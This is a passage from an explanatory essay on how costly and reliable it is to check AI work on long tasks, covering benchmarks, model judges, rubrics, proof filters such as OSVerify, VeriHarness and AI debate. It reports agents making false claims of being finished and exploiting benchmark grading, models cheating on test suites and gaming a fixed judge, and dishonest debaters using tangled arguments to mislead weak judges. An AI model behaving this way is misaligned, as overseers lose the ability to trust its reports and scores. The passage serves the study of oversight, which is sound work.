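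Even these checks had faults. Three defects in the software that ran the benchmark had prevented some tasks from producing a score. Files left over from one check could affect later ones, and hidden grading data could leak from one phase of a run to the next. The team separated the grader from the working agent, deleted its old logs before the agent resumed, searched successful runs for signs of access to hidden data, and reran those with problems. Checking more often makes it easier to see where a run went wrong, but it also gives the agent more chances to find the answers.

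The agents' claims to have finished were almost useless as evidence, since 92% came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed to be finished after seven minutes, and it made the claim an average of 24 times in the runs it failed. A program can reject those claims with almost no effort. If a person took ten minutes to check each one (a hypothetical figure), checking an average failed run would take four hours, longer than the run itself.

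*AutoLab* uses a different kind of task, in which an agent starts with software that works but is deliberately poor and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, built 36 such tasks from problems that researchers and engineers had met in their own work. At the end, a program runs the improved software on hidden inputs and measures, for example, how long it takes. The score for tasks about speed depends on ratios:

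score = ½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / reference time)

If the original software takes 100 seconds and a human expert's version takes 10, an agent that matches the expert scores 0.5, and one that gets the time down to 1 second scores 1. Scoring doesn't require knowing how the agent spent its 12 hours, so it takes nearly the same resources however long the agent works.

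But software can run faster by skipping part of its job, so some tasks require it to pass a correctness test before its speed counts. At least two experts reviewed each task, and the team also instructed an AI agent to search for ways to cheat, then repaired or removed any task it could exploit. The team kept reading the logs as it tested new models and patched a check whenever it found another exploit. The score is easy to calculate, but guarding it against exploits takes continuing work.

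Both benchmarks also rely on an existing solution, whereas a company usually gives an AI system a long task because nobody has done it yet.

### The cost of running long benchmarks

A program only has to run a test to check one answer, but researchers checking how good a model is also have to pay for the model's attempts, which get more expensive as tasks grow.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the price of running the newest models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Over the same period, the price of reaching any fixed score was falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

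Longer tasks add to this. GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $21 per task on the first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* and $68 on the second. The second version doubled the time limit, but it also included new tasks. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task, or about $30,600 for one run through all 77. The cheapest model, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4, cost about $285 for the whole set. All these figures use public prices without the discounts that providers often give for text a model has already processed.

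Spending also accelerated within each run, with 18% in the first hour, 31% in the second and 51% in the third. An agent resends the growing history of its work to the model at every step. If that history grew steadily from nothing, the split would be 11%, 33% and 56%, close to what Li and colleagues found. Discounts for repeated text would make the real increase smaller.

As a result, later successes cost more. Counting everything the models spent in each hour, a success cost an average of $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on each task it solved and $664 on each one it didn't. For every model, at least 83% of spending went to tasks it never solved.

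Where a program can score the result, checking an answer becomes cheaper relative to producing it as tasks get longer. This doesn't help someone who has to pay for failed runs, unless a check partway through can show which runs are worth continuing. Li and colleagues found this hard to judge early because 42% of the successes came after the first hour.

### Longer tasks in real research

Tasks in a company's research department don't have hidden tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete such tasks on their own. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

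These rates let us estimate how much checking each success needs. Suppose that checking an attempt takes a quarter of the time a person would need to do the task, as in GDPval, and that a reviewer has to read every attempt until one is good. A three-hour task then needs 45 minutes of checking per attempt, and a six-hour task needs 90 minutes.

| Checking time for one good result | March | October |
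|---|---|---|
| Three-hour task | 3.3 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Six-hour task | 11.5 hours | 4.3 hours |

In March, the reviewer would have saved time by doing either task herself. By October, checking took about half as long as doing the three-hour task and about 70% as long as doing the six-hour one. Reading each attempt takes the same share of the task's time in both cases, but agents fail at the longer task more often, so checking it takes a larger share overall.

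The calculation probably overstates the amount of checking, because researchers will often repair a flawed attempt instead of starting again. But it may understate the time each reading takes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

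OpenAI's agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks that would take two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work was probably no more than about three hours. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such gaps arise partly because benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which are tidier than real work. That seems right, and METR's results on judgement support it. But the two figures also come from different tasks, estimates of human time and mixtures of models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of checkability alone.

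### The Novelty Bottleneck

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a mathematical model of why people may have to work longer on longer tasks even when AI systems do most of the work. It treats a task as E separate decisions, such as what a button should do or which data to leave out. For some share of them, written ν (the Greek letter nu), the AI system can't predict what the person wants. These are the novel decisions, and the person has to explain them. She also has to check the work, correct mistakes and divide the task into pieces the system can handle. Her total effort is:

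H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three c's are the effort she spends per decision on checking, correcting and dividing. Since every term is multiplied by E, a task with ten times as many decisions takes ten times as much human effort.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel, and the person spends one unit of effort explaining each novel one. Checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and correcting a mistake takes 2. The AI system gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones, so it makes about 0.245 mistakes per decision. The person's average effort per decision is 0.30 for explaining, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correcting, or 0.84 in total.

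A stronger system gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, catches 80% of its own mistakes, and needs less checking. The person's effort then falls to 0.36 units per decision, so a task of 10,000 decisions takes 3,600 units instead of 8,400. A task of 20,000 decisions still takes twice as much effort as one of 10,000. Checking and correcting make up only about a sixth of the remaining effort, and nearly all the rest goes into explaining what the person wants.

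Automatic checks have a similar effect. Liang gives a second formula in which v runs from 0, when no program can check the work, to 1, when a program can check all of it:

H / E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

When 30% of decisions are novel, going from no automatic checking to complete automatic checking cuts human effort from 0.37 to 0.08 units per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. The remaining effort is partly explanation and partly a fixed 0.02 units of coordination per decision.

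The 0.8 in this formula is the share of its mistakes that an AI system corrects when a program can check its work. Liang chose this number, and the result depends on it. If the system corrected every mistake, the explaining term would be zero, leaving only the assumed coordination cost. A good test suite can replace explanation as well as checking, because a system that can try until the tests pass doesn't need every requirement in advance.

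### Testing the assumptions

Liang's model assumes that:

- each decision is independent and needs its own explanation;
- the share of novel decisions doesn't change with the length of the task;
- a person has to inspect at least a fixed share of the output;
- the person knows what she wants before the work starts;
- the AI system doesn't learn during the task.

The port of Bun is a good counterexample to the idea that people must make more decisions as a task grows. One requirement, that the new program behave like the old one, settled what hundreds of thousands of lines of code should do. Liang accepts that one instruction can settle many smaller decisions but still expects, without proof, that human effort will grow nearly as fast as the task. Sumner, Bun's creator, watched the port for most of its 11 days, though, so some of his effort may have grown with the size of the program.

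The assumption about inspection doesn't hold for formal proofs. People have to read the definitions and the statement of the Navier–Stokes theorem, but nobody has to read the Lean code that GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours writing to prove it. A proof can grow a hundredfold while its statement stays the same length. Liang accepts this exception and expects work such as strategy, design and writing to be hard to automate.

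Assuming that people know what they want is probably too generous to AI systems. In one of Liang's examples, somebody gives a system $10,000 and asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request takes one sentence, and the owner can check the earnings on a bank statement. But she may object if the app is legally dubious or collapses after six months. She might think of those conditions only when she sees a proposal, and a longer project gives her more proposals to react to.

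The result would change most if the system learned during a task. Suppose the chance that it needs an explanation is 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. The person then gives about 5 explanations in a task of 100 decisions and about 10 in a task of 10,000, so a task a hundred times as long needs only about twice as many explanations. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but argues that current systems don't learn in the way this requires. They can keep notes in the text they are working with, but they don't update their weights during a task.

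Liang also argues that people will have to check in regularly because small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a person who wants at least an 80% chance that a stretch of work contains no errors has to check every 22 steps. At 95% she has to check every 4 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. At any fixed reliability, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task. But each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, she needs only about a tenth as many checks, so if the error rate falls as quickly as tasks lengthen, the number of checks needn't grow.

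Adding people doesn't remove the bottleneck either. In Liang's model of a team, each added person shortens the work but must keep plans and output consistent with everyone else's, which is again the problem of interacting parts. For a project of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team has 100 people without AI and 18 with tools that make each person ten times as productive. Those tools cut the project's duration only from 100 units of time to 55, because the extra output takes longer to combine. Liang chose the model's values for illustration, and a project that divides cleanly into parts would gain much more.

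The simulations can't confirm the model, because the growth they show across task sizes follows from its assumptions. Liang acknowledges this and cites outside evidence instead. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in their own projects. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The model can explain the slowdown if most of the decisions were novel to the tools, but Liang didn't measure whether they were. The trial also didn't test the central claim, because it compared work with and without AI, not short tasks with long ones.

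OpenAI's figures cover tasks of different lengths, but they measure how often agents succeed, not how long people spend instructing and checking them. A direct test would record that time for tasks of, say, one, ten and a hundred hours, with the same people and tools. If Liang is right, the hundred-hour tasks would take about a hundred times as much of people's time as the one-hour tasks, and better tools would reduce the time for all three lengths by about the same factor.

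## Can AI systems do the checking in open-ended work?

If an expert needs 25 hours to review a 100-hour task, an obvious way to save money is to have an AI model review it instead. This model judge receives the task, a candidate answer and an instruction such as "decide whether this proof is correct". It writes out some reasoning and then a verdict, usually within minutes.

A model judging an answer may accept it on one run and reject it on the next, so developers often run the judge many times and use the share of rejections as a score. If 12 of 16 runs reject a proof, its score is 0.75.

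A judge can also apply a rubric one criterion at a time, as PaperBench's automatic grader did.

### Style, old facts and shared errors

Model judges can mistake length for quality. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, making the answers longer but no better. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Judges that compared two answers also tended to favour one position, such as the first. A developer can correct for this by running each comparison twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if the same answer wins both times. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

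A judge's knowledge can also be out of date. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it themselves, so a model can sometimes check an answer it could not have produced. The researchers then changed the facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but accepted both the new and the old cure when asked to check a proposed one.

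The new training text had included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often omits this too. An AI judge that relies on memory might therefore accept last year's tax rate in a memo. It can avoid this by looking up the current rate.

The most serious problem is that a judge may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer. If both misread a contract in the same way, the judge will confirm the error however many times it runs.

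### What a rubric leaves out

Developers increasingly have a model write the rubric as well. Chen and colleagues, whose work on test suites showed models inventing requirements, also ran a simpler test of how well models write down what counts as correct. They showed a model 15 words and a rule, such as "has eight or more letters", and asked it either to judge each word separately or to list every word that fitted the rule.

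The researchers scored both versions with F1, the measure used for PaperBench's judge. The largest model in the main comparison scored 0.77 when judging and 0.48 when listing, and the smallest scored 0.60 and 0.26. With lists of numbers and rules such as "is even", models scored 0.94 to 1.00 when judging and 0.66 to 0.79 when listing. The models lost points by leaving items out or including wrong ones as they wrote the list, not for lack of knowledge, since they could see every candidate.

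These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, the gap between judging and listing fell from 0.26 to 0.01. But the model had a simple rule to apply to each word, and no such rule exists for what a good business strategy must contain.

Omissions are also hard for a reviewer to notice. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and asked models to review them, the models noticed wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In records of 43,227 scored items from a system in use, omissions in model-written answer keys were about ten times as common as wrong inclusions, though that count relies on a judge's verdicts.

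Suppose a model writes 20 criteria for grading a memo on whether a company should expand into Brazil, and none mentions the exchange rate. A manager who reads the rubric can object to a silly criterion, but to notice the missing one she has to think through the decision herself, which is the work the rubric was meant to save her. If she doesn't notice it, the judge can give full marks to a memo that ignores the exchange rate. Chen and colleagues ran their controlled tests on lists and test suites, so applying their result to rubrics is a plausible inference.

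They also tested screening out bad checks by discarding any that reject an answer already known to be good. The test suites that passed this screening rejected at most about 5% of correct programs, but only 5% to 39% of the suites passed.

A company could screen a rubric in the same way by grading a memo that its experts already admire. That would expose invented requirements but not missing ones, because an excellent memo also gets full marks on a rubric with a gap. To find a gap, the company needs a memo that experts know is bad but that the rubric scores highly.

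### Finding errors in published papers

An AI judge is more useful if it points to a specific mistake, because an expert can then check one passage instead of the whole document. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues tested whether models could find such mistakes using SPOT, a collection of 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported were among the 91.

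If checking each report took an expert half an hour (an invented figure), she would spend about eight hours for every listed error found. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because the benchmark counts real but unrecorded errors as false alarms. Models have also improved a great deal since o3.

Ma, who proposed that authors publish diagrams of their arguments, still judged in May 2026 that automatic error detection missed far too much to filter scientific papers. One difficulty is that a flaw may lie in how distant passages relate. For example, an author can admit on page 9 that a sample was unrepresentative, then draw a conclusion on page 20 that requires a representative sample.

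### One-sided verification

When a filter chooses which proofs an expert reads, a false acceptance wastes some of the expert's time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery. Overall accuracy gives both errors the same weight. If 5% of proofs are good, a filter that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless, because the expert never sees the good ones.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix a limit on the share of good proofs that the filter may reject, such as 5%, and then try to reject as many bad ones as possible. Their system, OSVerify, works like this:

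1. A model splits the proof into two parts at a natural boundary, then splits each part again unless it is too short to divide.
2. For the whole proof and for each part, a model lists possible errors. It points to the passage and explains why the error would make the proof invalid. It always has the full proof, so it can check whether a missing step appears elsewhere.
3. A model considers each proposed error 16 times and decides each time whether it is imaginary, minor or serious.
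4. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one error received.
5. The system rejects the proof if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set so that at most 5% of good proofs are rejected.

For example, if one proposed error gets 15 "serious" verdicts out of 16 and the others get at most 3, the proof scores 15/16. One serious error invalidates a proof, so the system doesn't average across errors.

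The method relies on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one, which Paul Christiano also argued in his dispute with John Wentworth. Nie and colleagues tested this with the open model gpt-oss-120b by measuring how often it gave a randomly chosen bad item a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would do this half the time. The model did it 68% of the time when judging whole proofs and 90% of the time when judging proposed errors. The comparison isn't exact, because the items were different and another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, had labelled the errors as serious or not.

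The main alternative to OSVerify was voting, in which the model judges the whole proof 16 times. The researchers tested both methods on 94 proofs for the First Proof problems, which now number 20. When each method could reject at most 5% of the good proofs, voting rejected 35.9% of the bad proofs and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. Increasing the votes from 16 to 64 made no difference. After the researchers trained the model to recognise serious errors, OSVerify rejected 62.3% of the bad proofs.

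To see what this saves, suppose a system produces 1,000 proofs, of which 50 are good, and an expert takes 20 hours to read one, as assumed earlier. Experts read every proof that passes the filter. The number they read for each good one is the inverse of the earlier formula for the share of accepted answers that are good:

1 + (1 − p)f / (ps)

With OSVerify, 5% of the proofs are good (p = 0.05), 95% of the good ones pass (s = 0.95) and 42% of the bad ones pass (f = 0.42), so there are about 9.4 passing proofs for every good one that passes.

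| Filter | Bad proofs that pass | Proofs read per good one | Expert hours per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0 | 400 |
| Voting | 64.1% | 13.8 | 276 |
| OSVerify | 42.0% | 9.4 | 188 |
| OSVerify with training | 37.7% | 8.5 | 171 |

Over the whole batch, OSVerify without training saves about 4,200 hours compared with voting and about 11,000 compared with no filter, but the experts never see two or three of the 50 good proofs. On another set of proofs, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about 19 cents, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time. But even with the trained filter, experts spend most of their reading time on bad proofs.

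The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for testing. They also ran a fairer test on problems from the Putnam competition for university students, using 100 other correct solutions to set the threshold. OSVerify rejected 45 of 58 bad solutions and 2 of 50 good ones. No threshold for voting could reliably meet the 5% limit, so voting rejected nothing. All these tests used mathematics, where experts mostly agree on what counts as a serious error. In a field where experts disagree, nobody could be sure which proposals the filter should keep.

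Nie and colleagues also used stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each with a claimed solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections. OSVerify also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed in a paper on the Manin constant, a long-standing problem in number theory. Shurui Liu, one of Nie's co-authors, also co-wrote that paper.

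These successes are much better than o3's results, but the two are hard to compare. An expert using such a system also needs to know how many false alarms she will have to dismiss for each real mistake, which a list of confirmed mistakes doesn't show.

### Checking long professional tasks

Most professional work can't be checked the way a proof can. A financial report may rest on dozens of source files, and a reader can't tell from the report alone whether it used the right ones. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks such work against the files. The same model produces and judges the work, so any improvement comes from the checking method rather than a more capable judge.

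The system starts with ten attempts at the same task. The researchers' example uses three attempts to find a company's 2025 revenue. Two give 100 million dollars and one gives 120 million. One copy of the model examines the disagreement and finds that the 100 million comes from a draft and that the final report changed it to 120 million. Another copy looks for errors in the points all the attempts agree on, and finds in the source that the currency is euros, not dollars. A third copy reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it.

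The second copy is necessary because agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Zhang and colleagues examined ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of 434 tasks in banking, law and consulting. When all ten attempts gave the same answer on a point, that answer was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

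Across five collections of long tasks, VeriHarness raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Opus 4.8. Choosing the most typical attempt by majority vote added less than one point. Giving the model access to the files and asking it only to choose the best attempt, without the rest of the procedure, added about two points.

Model judges graded much of this work, so part of the gain could come from work that suits the judges without being better. But a program scored one collection, SpreadsheetBench 2, by recalculating each spreadsheet and comparing it with a correct one. The gains there were 4.9 and 4.2 points, somewhat smaller but still clear.

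Choosing among the ten attempts cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus, and correcting the chosen attempt cost about three times as much as choosing it. Producing the ten attempts cost more, about $40 per task, since Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or roughly $4 each. The system needs the ten attempts to find disagreements, so a company can't save that money by checking only one.

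VeriHarness still missed many shared errors. In about 70% of the shared errors it examined and wrongly confirmed, it had checked a correct earlier result while the mistake was in a later step. For example, it might confirm two revenue figures but miss that the growth rate calculated from them covers the wrong years. When the researchers let the model write its own checking instructions after seeing its failures, it wrote a rule that a recalculation matching the ten attempts is not confirmation. The new instructions raised scores on tasks it had not seen, but writing them required graded examples of past failures.

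An average score of 56 also means that many mistakes remain for a person to find. A client who receives the corrected report doesn't know which parts are wrong, so she still has to review it, though she may find fewer mistakes.

### Debate

OSVerify and VeriHarness have models look for mistakes in finished work. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and try to expose each other's errors in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. This is meant to let the judge settle questions that would be too hard to answer alone.

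The idea comes from interactive proofs, in which a checker questions somebody who claims to know an answer. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. He hides them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the friend always answers correctly. If they don't, she can only guess, and she has less than a one in a million chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers would convince him that the colours differ even though he can't see the difference.

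Debate uses an opponent to do the questioning. Suppose one debater claims that a program will print "yes" after about a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one step:

1. The debater writes down the contents of the program's memory at the halfway point.
2. The opponent chooses the half in which he thinks there is an error.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left.
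4. The judge checks that step.

Twenty rounds are enough because halving a million steps 20 times leaves one. If the claim is true, an honest debater records the true memory in each round, so the final step will be correct whichever halves the opponent chooses. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error in each round, and an honest opponent who finds it each time will lead the judge to a wrong step.

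In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge who works in polynomial time can settle questions in NP by reading a single argument, and every question in PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect debaters. PSPACE is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including who can force a win in many complicated board games.

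The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which can take an infeasible amount of computation. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent that can do exponentially more. In one version, the judge consults human judgement only a fixed number of times, however long the task is.

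Both results also assume that the dispute can be reduced to small questions that the judge answers correctly. One such question is whether a program took one step correctly. Whether a research topic is worth a year of work may not reduce to questions like this, and a judge who is biased about the small questions will decide the large one wrongly. The mathematics does not guarantee that training will produce debaters that find the winning honest strategy.

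### Arguments too tangled to refute

An honest debater may know that a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. For example, fast tests can show that the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because no smaller number except 1 divides it, and she splits the possible divisors into two ranges.

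Her opponent knows that one of the ranges contains a divisor, but finding it is practically impossible. He has to guess which range to attack, and then guess again about 3,300 times as the ranges shrink. He will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide the original, and the judge will side with the liar. In this example the judge could run the fast test herself, but many questions have no such test.

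Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. It is worse than ordinary lying because the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. She only has to produce a long argument in which every step looks reasonable.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed an answer in 2025 called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until the judge can settle it.

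Suppose an argument depends on all of its 1,000 steps. The estimator suspects a flaw but can't locate it, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. The prover can beat him only by showing that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't do if she doesn't know where the flaw is either. An argument therefore no longer wins just because it is too tangled for the estimator to find the flaw.

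The guarantee holds only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change it much. The 1,000-step argument is not stable. If each step had a 99.99% chance of being correct instead of 99.9%, the whole argument would have a 90% chance instead of 37%, and hardly anyone could tell the two step probabilities apart. An honest prover has to find an argument without this weakness, and for some true claims there may not be one.

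### Debate experiments

Experiments so far have tested much simpler debates than the theory describes. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a long story that the judge couldn't read. The debaters could quote passages, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without one.

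The judge gained a lot here because the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in the same year. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single model argue for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had extra information. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything but might not reason well enough. Long professional work has both problems, since a reviewer hasn't read all the files and may not be able to follow the reasoning even after reading them.

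In a more recent comparison by Nie and colleagues, a group of models debated whether a mathematical solution was correct. With the 5% limit, a vote after the debate rejected 78.8% of the bad solutions, while testing each error raised in the debate separately, as in OSVerify, rejected 84.6%. This suggests that much of the value of a debate lies in the specific errors it raises, though these debates had no weaker judge.

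### Evaluating work that people can't follow

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers will soon need methods of this kind just to measure AI systems. In about five years, mathematics benchmarks went from school arithmetic to problems that take experts days. If that continues, people will no longer be able to write hard enough questions, confirm the reference answers or judge the solutions. The paper calls this the post-comprehension regime.

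One proposal is to count an answer as correct if no critic can prove it wrong. A person can check a claim that line 12 of page 30 doesn't follow from line 11 without following the whole 50-page proof. This works only where wrong answers contain errors that somebody can check from a short excerpt. Even then, an answer that no critic has refuted could still be wrong, because the critics who tried may have missed an error.

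The researchers tested the idea by having eight models write 352 mathematics questions and answer one another's, which produced 2,464 candidate answers. The model that had written a question could accept an answer or attack it. The two sides could then debate for up to five turns each, and the other models voted. If the vote wasn't unanimous, people with advanced degrees decided. These judges spent about 90 hours in total, an average of roughly two minutes per candidate answer. If reading an answer in full took half an hour, a figure assumed here for illustration, reading all of them would have taken more than 1,200 hours.

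The resulting ranking of the models broadly matched their scores on ordinary mathematics competitions. Replacing the human judges with models, including the much weaker GPT-3.5, barely changed the ranking. GPT-3.5 could evidently judge many disputes about problems it couldn't solve, which supports the idea that a weaker judge can be enough.

Answers that nobody has refuted can still be checked against one another. When two models give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers, and it found conflicts in 160, or about 4%. For pairs of leading models, the rate was at most 0.4%. The researchers take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will go unrefuted as models improve. That is only partly reassuring, because two models that make the same mistake produce no conflict. In VeriHarness,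 when attempts by a single model agreed, the shared answer was wrong about a third of the time.

The test also used questions that experts could still judge with help from tools, and its models weren't trying to deceive anyone. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't study superhuman work directly, so they use weak judges as a stand-in. A weak judge who does well on ordinary disputes may do much worse against arguments that a stronger model has designed to mislead.

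Their argument that evaluation needs new methods is strongest for mathematics and software, where a counterexample or a failing test can settle a dispute. They caution against using the approach in areas such as policy analysis, where people disagree about what counts as correct. In the memo about Brazil, a critic could show that the author misread a market figure or forgot the exchange rate. The judge would still have to decide how much the exchange rate matters, and no excerpt from the memo would settle that.

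## What follows when only some work is cheap to check?

Developers train AI systems by checking their answers, and companies must decide whether AI work is worth the cost of checking before they use it. Differences in this cost may therefore affect what AI systems learn to do well and how much of their work people use without checking it.

### How a check trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times and a check scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the model so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight attempts are wrong, they all have the average score and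 the model learns nothing from them.

A training run of 1,000 steps, with 32 problems per step and eight attempts at each, needs 256,000 of these scores. At a cent each, they cost $2,560. If an expert charged $500 to read each attempt, the scores would cost $128 million, and training would have to wait for the expert.

In July 2025 Jason Wei proposed a rule that he called verifier's law. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how checkable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. Wei lists five conditions:

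- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the score closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

A continuous reward would help with the eight wrong answers, because the closest one would score above the rest. Wei notes that most benchmarks mark answers only right or wrong, but that averaging over many problems still gives a graded score.

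Wei mainly argues that a neural network learns most when these conditions hold, because training can then take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly guesses and checks. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

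The rule is hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". Checking a proposed pair of 1,000-digit prime factors is quick, exact and easy to repeat, yet reinforcement learning probably wouldn't teach a model to find them, because every attempt would score zero. A defender could reply that the task isn't possible to solve, but if that reply is always available, no failure can count against the rule.

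Wei's list also doesn't require that a check keep working when a model is trying to pass it, which matters a great deal in training. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a good check, which requires that a model trained against the check can't regularly get false claims approved.

The same paper simulates using a poor check to choose among finished answers. The check's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real quality, where 1 would be perfect. Picking the highest-scoring of 4,096 answers achieved 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect check would have given. On a bell curve, the highest of 4,096 scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above average, but the real quality of that answer is on average only half as far above average.

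Half the improvement is still useful. But training can also shift the model's answers towards those that the check overrates. In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained models to score well with a fixed AI judge. The judge's scores kept rising, while a more trusted measure of quality rose and then fell.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* concludes that checks stay reliable when models are trained against them only in formal settings, such as proof kernels, running programs and the rules of games. Running programs may not belong on that list, since models have learned to cheat on test suites.

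### Evidence from mathematics and fiction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Each problem has a definite answer, so a program can check the answer. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

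The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors can't explain much of the rise, because even if they had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible, a perfect model would still have scored 58%. The errors also show that reliable answer keys are hard to write, even for mathematics.

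The speed of this improvement fits Wei's rule, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that the world a mathematical claim describes is the formal system itself, so a checker can't leave out part of that world the way a simulator of falling objects might leave out the air. The FrontierMath scores therefore show how fast AI can improve when checking is nearly perfect, but not how much improvement slows as checking gets harder.

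Models have also improved at work that programs can't grade. For example, OpenAI's score on GDPval more than doubled in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained models directly on open-ended work. They used small open models, mainly Qwen3-4B, and had them write short stories. When the model wrote several stories and picked its favourite, a stronger model usually preferred that choice to a single attempt, so the small model could recognise better stories than it typically wrote. The training used this ability:

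1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs on one criterion, such as the coherence of the plot.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats.
4. Every 100 steps, the researchers add another criterion. The newest counts for half the reward, and the older ones share the other half.

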